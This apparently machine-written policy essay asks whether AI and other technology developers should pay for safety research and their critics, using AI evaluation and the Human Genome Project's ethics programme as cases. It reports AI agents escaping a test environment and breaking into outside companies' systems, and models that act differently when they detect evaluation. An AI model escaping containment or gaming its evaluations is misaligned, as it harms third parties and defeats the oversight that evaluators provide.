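# Should developers of high-stakes technologies pay for safety research and for their critics?

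## What developers might be asked to pay for

People who build or promote a powerful technology usually have more money and better information than the people who test it or argue against it. One proposed remedy is to make developers pay for research on the harm their technology may do, and perhaps also for criticism of it. A developer here is an organisation that builds a technology and expects to gain from its use. Governments, regulators and companies have tried something like this in genome research, vehicle emissions, hearings on pipelines and power plants, solar geoengineering and, since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI).

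AI illustrates the size of the gap. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, and studies whether the companies building them could lose control of them. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook, told investors in October that it expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026. The upper figure is more than 10,000 times METR's contributions. The comparison is loose because the years differ and Meta's figure covers the whole company, but even if METR's contributions had since grown tenfold, the ratio would still be about a thousand to one.

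Information is distributed just as unevenly. Most outside assessments of AI rely on published documents and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for regular outside audits of AI companies. Such material rarely shows the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Money alone does not fix this, so "paying" here can also include contributing computing time, staff hours or access to things a developer normally keeps private.

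### Frontier models and how people test them

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls models and systems "general-purpose" if they can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code and generating images.

The definition of the frontier would determine which companies could be asked to pay. Brundage and colleagues include any general-purpose system that is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of standard tests. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 uses computing power instead, covering foundation models (large models that other products can build on) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A fixed threshold is easier to administer, and companies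 can tell in advance whether it covers them. But computing power is only a proxy for capability, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Early rules were based on the computing used in a model's initial training, and developers now get more of their improvement from later training and from extra computation while the model works out an answer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids fixed thresholds and defines the frontier by what the models can do.

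OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best-known frontier AI developers. Mistral, xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies also train models at or near the frontier. Meta calls Muse Wonder its first frontier model, but The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) cautioned that Meta's claims about the model still had to hold up to outside testing.

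This kind of testing is called evaluation. A capability evaluation measures how well a model does the tasks it is set. A propensity evaluation tests what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives the people instructing it. Brundage and colleagues reserve "verification" for checking a particular claim, such as a company's statement about how much computing it used, and use "assessment" for evaluation, verification or both.

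The results of safety tests can be expensive for the developer. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests are also getting harder to do well. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that a dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

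In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI (2026) published a notice about the incident on July 21 and brought in METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to assess the models' behaviour. On August 26, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report and the two outside organisations released a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report showed that the company had missed several warning signs, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates to weeks before the break-in. The public therefore had mainly the company's own account of that earlier period.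 The breach made outside assessment, previously a specialist concern, a subject of public debate.

### Four things the money could buy

A developer might pay for its own safety work, for safety research by outsiders, for an independent assessment of its products, or for critics who would rather the product did not exist. The payer's control does more harm with each successive item.

A developer's own safety work includes testing models, building safeguards and investigating failures. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic went back through its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, an opinion article in favour of independent verification, that nobody detected the intrusions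 when they happened. Outsiders could hardly have done this review, because they did not have the records. But Anthropic chose to look and to disclose what it found, and another company might have done neither. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. The employer has almost total control over this work, but the damage is limited because everyone knows whose employees did it and can discount the result.

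Outside research appeals to companies partly because it is harder to discount. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, has worked with OpenAI on training methods meant to prevent scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists among the results of this joint work a demonstration that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. This finding was published even though it is awkward for any company that relies on evaluations. A developer that supports research like this probably influences the choice of questions more than the answers. If it declines to support a study, there may be no results to suppress, and readers of the published work cannot see what is missing.

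An independent assessment judges a developer's own product, or its claims about the product, and a bad result can delay a release or frighten off customers. The METR and Redwood analysis of the Hugging Face breach is an example, and it shows that the company that pays can influence a report without editing it, by fixing in advance the dates it may cover. The investigators spent six days on site in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Brundage and colleagues add a slower kind of pressure. Assessors need the company's cooperation to see its next model, and may hold back findings that would put this at risk.

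Moving the work back in-house would give the people doing it better access but make their findings less credible. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes this trade-off for audits. In-house staff have the best access and continuity, while outside firms look more independent but know less of the context and create security risks. The paper favours an internal head of audit who can call in outside specialists. That may help a company find its own mistakes, but it does less to help the public judge whether to believe the company.

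Developers might also be asked to pay their critics. Funded dissent is criticism or opposition that the other side pays for, directly or indirectly. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, is an example of a group that such funding might reach, not an example of one that takes developers' money. Longterm Wiki's *Pauseai Us*, a summary of the group's tax filing, puts the group's 2024 revenue at $288,000, nearly all of it from donations. That is about a fiftieth of METR's contributions in the same year.

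Even a little control by the developer defeats the purpose of funding critics. An assessor who accepts a narrow scope can still report truthfully within it and tell readers how narrow it was, but a campaign group that lets a company approve its arguments is no longer in opposition. A group that depends on the company's goodwill for next year's budget may also soften its criticism without being asked. Yet a company that funds its opponents without controlling them is financing people who may stop it, which is why a developer would volunteer for the other three kinds of spending long before this one.

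### Who would pay, and what would bind them

The duty falls on the proponent, who is often but not always the developer. A proponent is anyone who seeks approval or support for a technology or project. A hospital group that lobbies for permission to use a diagnostic model trained by someone else is a proponent but not a developer. A company that trains a model only for its own researchers is a developer, and becomes a proponent only when it seeks approval or support.

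Which companies to charge depends on what the money is for. Brundage and colleagues limit their audits to developers, leaving out companies that deploy other people's models, because developers control what a system can fundamentally do. That is a good reason to charge developers if the aim is to find dangers in the model. But for a fair hearing on whether a pipeline should cross a valley, the applicant is the natural payer, and it hardly matters which contractor would lay the pipe.

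An obligation to pay can come from the law, a promise or morality, and people arguing about AI companies easily confuse the three.

A legal requirement applies whether or not a company agrees to it, and someone other than the company decides whether it has complied. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in frontier AI was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to write some practices into law. In August, Freedman and Hadfield were urging the US Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, which would create licensed Independent Verification Organizations to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. No company has to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but those that do must undergo independent external evaluation if they can find qualified assessors, and in return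 they are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Courts can also hold a company responsible for what it has done, which is different from making it fund research beforehand. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and cited the Hugging Face breach, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even a law that requires an assessment may not specify who pays the assessor.

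Only a company's concern for its reputation holds it to a pledge, and the company has a large say in what the pledge meant. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Several safety researchers said that the terms fell far short of the promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. It also presented the assessments as support for another commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent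 assessment of its safety controls. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found it plausible that OpenAI had met the accord and clear that it had not met Altman's pledge. No court or regulator is responsible for deciding which promise counts. Thezvi was still glad that the assessments were happening, given that nobody had forced them on the company.

If developers have a moral duty to pay for safety research, a company that keeps the money does wrong even if it breaks no law or pledge. Companies' current practice is poor evidence for or against such a duty, because a developer may welcome assessors for ordinary business reasons. Brundage and colleagues mention winning the trust of hesitant customers and standing out in competitive bids for contracts. A legal charge does not imply wrongdoing either, since a restaurant can be charged for its hygiene inspection even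 if it has never made anyone ill.

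## Deciding whether developers owe the money

The case for charging developers starts from four observations. Developers gain when a regulator approves their projects, they expose other people to risk, they know more about that risk than anyone else, and the people at risk struggle to raise money. Each observation supports a separate argument, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Gain from approval

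Valiante and Bogart (1993), in *Helping "Concerned Volunteers Working out of Their Kitchens"*, give this rationale for charging developers who come before Canadian regulators. A developer benefits "financially and otherwise" if the regulator approves its project. The regulator will probably make a better decision for the public if it also hears from the people who stand to lose. Many of them cannot afford lawyers and expert witnesses, so the developer should pay for these.

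The argument that developers owe money because they benefit is weak. A café next to a new railway station gains from the station's approval, but nobody bills the café for the hearing. The railway company also wants a favourable decision, which may not be the same as a sound one. The argument is stronger if it rests on who caused the expense. Residents would not need to hire a hydrologist if the company had not applied to dig a tunnel, whether or not the application succeeds.

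But this version only works where a company has applied for permission. Valiante and Bogart accept that their model needs an identifiable proponent who has the money and whom a regulator can order to pay. Pipeline companies apply for permits, but a company releasing an AI model often doesn't need permission, so there is no hearing it could be ordered to pay for.

### Risk to other people

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the polluter-pays principle in 1972. The OECD's *Recommendation on the Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974) describes it as an economic principle for allocating the costs of pollution control. If a paper mill has to pay to keep the river clean, the price of paper includes that cost, and buyers take it into account.

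The best-known statement of the polluter-pays principle, Principle 16 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), is heavily qualified. National authorities "should endeavour" to make those who cause environmental costs bear them, on the view that a polluter ought "in principle" to pay for the pollution. They should also have regard to the public interest and avoid distorting international trade and investment. Principle 16 therefore sets a policy goal for governments without giving anyone a right to charge a company. It also concerns pollution, which an untested technology may not have caused.

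The principle covers such a technology only if it applies to risk as well as harm. The argument is then that anyone who exposes others to a risk for their own purposes should pay the reasonable cost of controlling it. Developers of hazardous technologies expose others to risk, and nobody can control a risk without first finding and measuring it. So developers should pay for safety research before any harm occurs.

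Governments have already accepted much of this extension. The OECD's *Recommendation concerning the Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle to Accidental Pollution* (1989) covers fixed installations hazardous enough to need precautions beyond the site, except nuclear and military ones. Under it, operators should pay for reasonable preventive measures that the authorities introduce before an accident. The authorities may also charge them for special licensing procedures, detailed inspections and an emergency plan for the particular plant. Another OECD text, a *Recommendation of the Council* on oil spills, includes what the authorities spent beforehand on preparing to respond in the cost of responding to a spill. The European Union (2004) based its environmental liability directive on the same principle, making operators financially liable for an imminent threat of damage as well as for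 damage itself.

These texts support some kinds of safety research better than others. The OECD requires the charge to be directly connected to preventing accidents or controlling pollution at the installation in question. An outside test of whether a particular AI model helps novices make biological weapons is close to an inspection. A study of why language models in general deceive people is much less like one, and a company could reasonably ask why it should pay for it when a rival's models deceive people too.

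Some people will also deny that there is a risk to control, in which case the charge assumes what the research is supposed to find out. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration partly answers this objection. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. Research is usually among the cheapest of these measures and may settle the dispute. Some evidence of a threat is still necessary, or anyone could invent a danger and demand money to study it. The Hugging Face incident is enough evidence of the threat from AI agents that break into other companies' computers. The evidence for a risk of human extinction is far more indirect, and people who dispute that risk will also dispute a charge based on it.

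There is also a philosophical difficulty, because a harm takes two parties. A factory's smoke bothers nobody if nobody lives nearby. Wagner (2004) openly sets this difficulty aside in *Commons Ignorance*, a study of why environmental law produces so little information. She assumes that a polluter, or a maker of poorly tested toxic products, imposes a risk that the other side does not impose in return. The assumption is most plausible for bystanders. A customer who buys an AI service has accepted some risk in exchange for a benefit, but Hugging Face had agreed to no such exchange when the agents attacked it.

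### Who has to prove what

Whoever bears the burden of proof must produce evidence, and loses if it is missing. Developers can usually study their products' harms more cheaply than outsiders can, but they have reasons not to. If outsiders must prove harm before a regulator or court can act, the evidence may never exist. Developers should therefore bear the burden of proof and pay for the research needed to meet it.

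Wagner illustrates the premises with a shared pasture. The cattle owners know best how many cows they have and how much the cows eat, but they are reluctant to tell anyone, and they insist that the herd fertilises the grass. She argues that most US environmental laws excuse companies from studying the effects of what they do, and that a company that volunteers bad news is more likely to be fined than thanked. Her earlier article, *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 per cent of the chemicals then in commerce. Pesticides were an exception, because their makers had to run prescribed toxicity tests to put them on the market or keep them there.

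AI companies fit part of this description. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers make so little about their testing public that outsiders can hardly check their safety claims. But outsiders can try out a released model themselves, which villagers can't do with a factory's waste pipe, and some developers do publish unfavorable results.

It is harder to decide how much a developer should have to prove. In her earlier article, Wagner distinguishes uncertainty that more testing would remove from what the physicist Alvin Weinberg called trans-scientific questions, which people can ask of science but science cannot answer. In one of her examples, an experimenter who wanted to show with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one laboratory animal in a million would have to dose three million animals and keep another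 three million for comparison.

The figure of three million comes from probability. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance that *n* dosed animals all stay healthy is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. By the same calculation, showing that an AI agent does something disastrous in fewer than one run in a million takes about three million runs without a disaster. A developer might manage that for short tasks, but the result would count only if the agent behaved the same way in tests as in real use, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A law that demanded proof of safety to this standard would amount to a ban. The argument instead supports a duty to run the tests that a reasonable investment would pay for, and to bear the consequences of not having run them.

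The argument that developers should pay for safety research gives no reason to let them conduct it. Wagner expects companies facing high stakes not just to stay silent but to spend money discrediting public research. If she is right, someone other than the developers should run the studies.

### Critics who cannot raise money

Suppose a utility's proposal would cost each of a million households $10 a year. Together they would lose $10 million a year, so an expert who charges $100,000 to challenge the proposal would be a bargain. But no single household will pay $100,000 to save $10, and each would keep its $10 if somebody else paid. This free-rider problem leaves the opposition with less money than the households' combined interests would justify, while the utility, which would collect the whole $10 million, has a strong incentive to hire experts. So someone should make up the difference.

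Valiante and Bogart apply this reasoning to consumer and environmental groups. They quote the legal scholar R. C. Cramton, who observed that government agencies rarely respond to interests that nobody represents in their proceedings.

The argument shows that there is a shortage, but not that the developer should fill it, since a government could do so instead. Some critics also do not speak for a scattered public. A rival company, for example, may oppose a project for commercial reasons. Valiante and Bogart dislike schemes that reimburse any useful participant, because some of the money goes to businesses that could afford to participate without it. They would base reimbursement mainly on financial need.

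It is easier to show that a group of critics needs money than to show that many people agree with it. PauseAI US's small income might mean that many people agree with the group but leave the donating to others, or that few people agree with it, and its accounts don't show which. Diffuse interests may also favour a technology. Patients whom a new drug would help are as hard to organise as patients whom it would harm, so a fund for diffuse interests would have to be open to both.

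### Research, opposition or both

The polluter-pays argument and the argument from information support making developers pay for safety research, but not for opposition to their products. Inspecting a plant or testing a model reduces risk or uncertainty whether or not the product should exist. A ban may be the surest form of prevention, as opponents might reply, but whether to ban the product is the question in dispute, and a developer cannot owe money on the assumption that the product should be banned.

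The arguments from gain and from free riding apply to both safety research and critics. A study of pipeline corrosion and a farmer's objection to the route can each improve a regulator's decision, and free riding leaves both research and campaigns short of money. The case for funding opponents depends on both arguments. The farmer lacks money because of free riding, and the company should provide it because the company is applying to build the pipeline. Together, the arguments justify paying opponents to take part in a decision, but not to run a general campaign. If AI companies had to apply for licences, an applicant might owe a group like PauseAI US the cost of expert evidence at the hearing, but nothing towards a march.

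### Objections

Many economists would say that taxes should pay for safety knowledge because it is a public good. Once someone publishes a way to detect deception in AI models, every developer can use it, so no developer has much reason to pay for it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil argues that AI companies should pay for the harm they do, but accepts that even then they would underinvest in safety research. He suggests prizes, subsidies and philanthropy. The best reply is that a public good needs compulsory funding, but a government could compel developers to provide it instead of taxpayers at large. If every developer has to contribute, none can free ride on the others. The case for using taxes is still strong for basic research, which benefits almost everyone, but weak for tests of a single product, because the results are of limited use to anybody else.

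Another objection is that developers' money biases research, because studies tend to favour whoever paid for them. This is a good reason not to let a company pick its researchers, but it doesn't justify exempting the company from charges. Corporation tax also comes from companies, and few people think it corrupts the universities it helps to fund. However, a body funded entirely by charges on one industry might be slow to conclude that the industry should close, because the body would lose its income.

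Making a company pay for speech against itself raises a question of free expression. The US Supreme Court considered a related case in 1986, *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission*. The company sent more than three million customers a newsletter with their bills, and some issues carried political editorials. California's utilities commission let a consumer group that opposed the company in rate hearings use the spare space in the envelopes four times a year to raise funds and tell customers whatever it liked.

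The Court threw out the order. Four justices supported the lead opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. They objected that the order made the company spread a message it might disagree with, and that the commission had chosen the speaker because it opposed the company. A dissenting justice thought the order differed little from the everyday regulation of commercial messages. The four justices also wrote that the state might be justified in charging the company the "reasonable expenses" of responsible groups that represent the public at such hearings. A company that pays a witness's fee through a regulator does not have to deliver the testimony or seem to agree with it. The remark about expenses was not needed to decide the case, and it concerned a regulated utility in one country, but it suggests that the justices' objection is weakest where a regulator needs the evidence, and much stronger against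 a charge that pays for advertisements attacking the payer.

The charge may also fall hardest on small entrants. If an outside assessment costs $5 million, that is a tenth of the budget for a company that spends $50 million developing a model, but a thousandth for one that spends $5 billion. The larger company may even welcome a rule that keeps competitors out. Charging each company a share of its spending would solve most of this problem. Exempting small companies is harder to defend, because they can also build something dangerous. It would be better to assess their products and have other developers or the public pay part of the cost. The OECD allows limited aid to operators in special circumstances. Valiante and Bogart found that the available evidence did not support the claim that Ontario's funding law discouraged worthwhile projects, although projects that were never proposed would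 be hard to count.

A company that has paid may come to treat the payment as permission. Some proposals make the exchange explicit. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay that is wary of broad liability for AI, describes a compromise in which developers accept a central regulator in return for partial or complete protection from lawsuits. The law can keep payment separate from permission. Under the OECD's 1989 principles, a government that charges an operator for controlling pollution after an accident can still claim other costs from it. A statute on safety research could similarly provide that paying does not give a company approval or immunity. The danger is greater with voluntary payments, because the company drafts the terms and also writes the public announcement.

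### Promoters who will not profit

Universities and charitable foundations also promote risky technologies, sometimes without expecting to make money. For example, a university team might want to release particles into the upper atmosphere to test whether they could cool the planet, using a grant from a foundation that lobbies for such research.

The polluter-pays argument applies fully to the team. The people under the particles face the same risk whether or not anyone profits, and the OECD defines an operator as the person in charge of an installation, without mentioning profit. The team also knows the most about its own experiment, so it should have to show that it has run reasonable tests. If it needs a permit, it causes the expense of the hearing just as a company would. Valiante and Bogart include ministries, municipalities and state-owned corporations among the proponents that may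 have to pay.

The foundation's position is different if it only lobbies, because it then releases nothing and may know little that is not already public. The argument from gain applies only weakly, since the foundation gains the success of a cause it believes in, and its opponents could say the same of themselves. But a foundation that pays for the experiment helps impose the risk, and it is probably also the only party with money. A sensible rule would include the cost of safety research and of any hearing in the grant, so that a laboratory that cannot pay is not left with the bill.

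### Liability, taxes and levies

Even if developers owe something, an earmarked levy (a compulsory charge whose proceeds go to a stated purpose) is only one way to collect it. The table compares the levy with two alternatives.

| | Who pays | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | The developer that a court holds responsible, or its insurer | After someone suffers harm and sues | A court |
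| General tax | All taxpayers | Before harm, in each year's budget | Legislators and officials |
| Earmarked levy | The developers that the law covers | Before harm, on a schedule | Legislators set the charge, and a separate body can choose the recipients |

Unlike the other options, liability doesn't require an official to work out how much research is enough. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does should, in theory, keep spending on safety as long as doing so saves it money. Weil argues that ordinary negligence law is too weak for this, because the victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. He would apply strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, just as a tiger's owner must pay if it bites someone, however good the cage was.

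Wagner's earlier article explains why liability can instead discourage research. The victim of a toxic product has to show that the product caused the illness. Without studies by the manufacturer, the victim has no evidence of this, so a manufacturer that does them may be helping the victim's case. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because the victim would still have to prove causation, though not carelessness. The problem is smaller where harm is immediate and easy to trace, as it may be when an AI agent leaves records of a break-in.

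Courts could also treat the failure to test as negligence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case over a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found the owner at fault, even though going without one was common practice, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that skipped a cheap and obvious test might likewise be found negligent, even if its rivals skipped it too.

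Very large harms are a separate problem because a company cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance. Beyond that point, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. Whether this works depends on how common such near misses are. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion in any one case. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can spread the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe across them. If there are only ten, the most courts can collect is $100 billion. Nobody knows the ratio for AI. The Hyperdimensional essay gives another reason for doubt, which is that managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme risks instead of spending money to reduce them.

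A government can cap an industry's liability when the possible damage is too large to insure. The United States does this for nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the industry's liability for an accident to the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the harm an accident could do.

A general tax avoids these difficulties and suits research that has no obvious beneficiary or no proponent to charge. But it makes people pay for studying risks that others create for profit, and any budget can cut the funding. Canada's federal government used to give individuals and non-profit groups up to $35,000 at each level of court for test cases on equality and language rights. Valiante and Bogart report that it abolished the programme in its February 1992 budget. In Ontario, a legal aid committee recommended ending group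 funding in environmental cases, largely because they cost so much more than the other cases competing for the same money. A government that is keen on a technology may have further reasons to neglect research into its dangers.

An earmarked levy is more secure, and it charges the companies that create the risk, in line with the polluter-pays argument. Under the OECD's 1989 principles, the general budget covers the authorities' ordinary costs, but hazardous installations can be charged special fees to fund accident prevention and control. Companies will pass some of the cost on to customers. This is part of the principle's purpose, but it can reduce support for a scheme. Alberta's utilities board became less willing to make companies pay intervenors' costs as the amounts grew, because households ended up paying them through their bills.

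A levy needs a definition of who owes it, and companies will try to fall outside that definition. Unless the levy varies with risk, a careful developer pays as much as a reckless one of the same size. A levy can fund the research that liability discourages, but it gives companies no reason to act on the results, so a government that introduced one would still need to let injured people sue.

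## Reserving part of the budget: the Human Genome Project

A set-aside reserves a fixed share of a project's budget for studying the project's risks or social effects. Unlike a levy, it doesn't transfer the developer's money to someone else. Some people now propose set-asides for AI companies. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, had one, and the programme it funded outlived the project and has now run for more than three decades.

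Two US government agencies ran the American part of the project: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the Department of Energy (DOE), which wanted better ways to measure the biological effects of radiation. Both were proponents of the project, but they were spending public money and did not expect a profit. Their experience can show how a set-aside works, but not how a company would behave under one.

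### A promise at a press conference

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, took charge of the NIH's genome research in autumn 1988. Answering a reporter's question at a press conference, he committed 3 to 5 per cent of the budget to studying the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the new genetics. Official studies had already warned that employers and insurers might misuse genetic tests, but nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay for research on the problem. One senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". The commitment surprised the congressional subcommittee that funded the NIH as much as it surprised the scientists, according to Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science*, an account by the philosopher who ran the NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994. Many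 people later assumed that Congress had imposed the commitment.

The DOE made no such promise until Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. Watson warned that Congress would "chop your head off" if the department did not fund ethics, as Hanna (1995) recounts in a critical review of the programme for the Institute of Medicine. The DOE then committed 3 per cent of its genome research money to ethics.

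Watson's motives are uncertain. He later wrote that science affects society and depends on it, so scientists should plan for both. Juengst adds a more self-interested reason, that people are more likely to tolerate genetic research if the law protects them from its misuse. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the programme's working group, remembered Watson saying he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) repeat her story in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*. It is one person's recollection, and Watson may have been joking. The story also fits badly with the fact that he insisted on appointing a biologist who was sceptical of the project to the working group and suggested that the ELSI share might rise to 10 per cent.

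Any later director could have dropped Watson's promise. In June 1993 Congress made it law by reserving "not less than 5 percent" of the budget of the NIH's genome centre for proposals on the ethical and legal issues. The centre, now the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), applies the minimum to its extramural budget, the money it gives to researchers elsewhere. The requirement did not cover the DOE, which stayed at 3 per cent and eventually closed its ELSI programme. Legal protection may explain why only the NIH's programme survived, although the DOE's was also much smaller and at one point had only one staff member.

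### How the money reached researchers

The genome centre held the NIH's share and published calls for proposals. The 1990 call listed nine topics, ranging from fairness in insurance to past misuses of genetics. Researchers designed their own studies and applied. NIH staff sent each application to a panel of outside reviewers, who might include lawyers, theologians, philosophers and geneticists, and the centre's advisory council then reviewed it again. Unlike other NIH fields, ELSI had no standing panel. Staff chose different reviewers for each application, and Hanna thought this left nobody with an overall view of what the programme was funding.

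By September 1991 the centre had funded 25 grants and ten national conferences. Some money went to clinical studies, including $1 million for eight institutions to study how people coped with learning they carried a cystic fibrosis mutation. Some went to work with no immediate use, such as a historian's study of how biologists came to think of DNA as information. The DOE was more inclined to commission the work it wanted. It paid for studies of genetic privacy that produced a model law, which reached the Maryland legislature as a bill in 1995.

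A separate working group of seven, chaired by the clinical psychologist Nancy Wexler, advised both agencies. The group could suggest research topics, hold public meetings, set up task forces and write to other parts of government, but it had no power to stop or change any genome research. Its members were officially temporary consultants whom the genome centre's director could dismiss at any time, and for its first few years it had no research staff. The group could publish its views, but the director of the NIH told Congress in 1991 that any proposal for legislation would go through the health department and possibly the White House, where officials could agree or disagree with it. Hanna found that members of the working group were named as researchers on some ELSI grants, though she saw no evidence that they had influenced the awards.

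### What a fixed share bought

The programme had spent almost $20 million by 1994, according to Juengst. By the end of the 1999 fiscal year, the NIH had spent more than $58 million on ELSI and the DOE $18.2 million. The table gives Dolan and colleagues' annual figures for the NIH and a later figure from NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

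| Fiscal year | ELSI budget | Extramural budget | ELSI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.57 million | – | – |
| 2016 | $18.9 million | – | – |
| 2018 | $21 million | $391 million | 5.37% |
| 2019 | $21 million | $405 million | 5.19% |
| 2020 | $22 million | $430 million | 5.12% |
| 2021 | $23 million | $437 million | 5.26% |
| 2023 | $23.5 million | – | – |

Few critics of a technology have had such dependable funding. But the share has stayed so close to 5 per cent that the legal minimum seems to have become the normal amount. The sum also depends on which budget the percentage applies to. *Director's Update* (Hutter, 2026), a presentation by the institute's then acting director, gives NHGRI's whole budget for 2026 as $663.2 million. Five per cent of that would be about $33 million, nearly $10 million more than the institute set aside in 2023.

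Nobody derived the percentage from an estimate of how much research the subject needed. Watson had improvised his range. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly chaired the working group in 1996, called the split between 95 per cent for sequencing and 5 per cent for social consequences absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?" According to Juengst, the first $10 million or so that the programme spent, over several years, was about what a single leading genome scientist received in 1993.

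The money did create a field of research. Dolan and colleagues write that before the programme there was virtually no literature on the social effects of new technologies, apart from narrow technical assessments and some sociology. Researchers around the world have since produced thousands of articles and books. In 2023 the programme spent 60 per cent of its budget on studies proposed by researchers, 22 per cent on research centres and other projects initiated by its staff, and 11 per cent on training. Other governments copied the idea. In 2001, for example, the Netherlands reserved 4 per cent of a €189 million genomics budget, or about €7.6 million.

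### Results in law and practice

The programme's role is easiest to trace in the rules for genetic research. Geneticists looking for a disease gene often study large families, and the federal rules on human subjects did not cover how to recruit distant relatives or whether to tell them about uncertain early findings. Scientists and patients' groups raised the problem at a programme-sponsored conference in February 1991. A second funded meeting, in June 1992, showed that research teams were following their own, contradictory rules. That October, the genome centre and the NIH office that interprets the federal rules brought geneticists and ELSI researchers together to work on guidance. The office then added a chapter to the guidebook it supplies to every research ethics board in the country. This subject was not on the working group's list of priorities or in the centre's calls for proposals.

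The cystic fibrosis studies had a more modest effect. Hanna argued that they came too late to influence the debate about mass testing. By early 1993, she wrote, the test had become much cheaper and more accurate, and the debate had died down. But she and Juengst agree that the studies set a precedent for measuring a new genetic test's psychological effects as well as its medical accuracy. The National Cancer Institute, for one, adopted the practice.

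In 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to interpret the Americans with Disabilities Act as protecting people whose genes put them at risk of disease. The commission refused, and Hanna reported that it had adopted none of the group's recommendations. By 1995, however, the commission agreed that the Act covered all genetic testing before employment. The group had started the argument, but the Justice Department and a Senate committee had joined it by then, and either may have had more influence on the commission's decision.

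A task force on insurance, which included insurers and consumer groups, concluded in 1993 that the only secure way to prevent genetic discrimination was to stop basing people's health coverage on their individual risk. The Clinton administration put the recommendations into its health reform bill, which failed. A narrower law in 1996 stopped insurers from treating a genetic prediction as a pre-existing condition in someone who was not ill.

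NHGRI also credits ELSI research with adding momentum to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, and with informing the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene. The institute is describing its own programme, and Congress might have passed the 2008 law anyway. The evidence on patents is somewhat better. Dolan and colleagues report that ELSI findings went into a government advisory committee's report, which became part of the evidence against the company that held the patents. Hanna had criticised the working group for neglecting commercial questions, including patents. If she was right, researchers did well to pursue a subject the programme's own advisers had passed over.

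### The quarrel over policy

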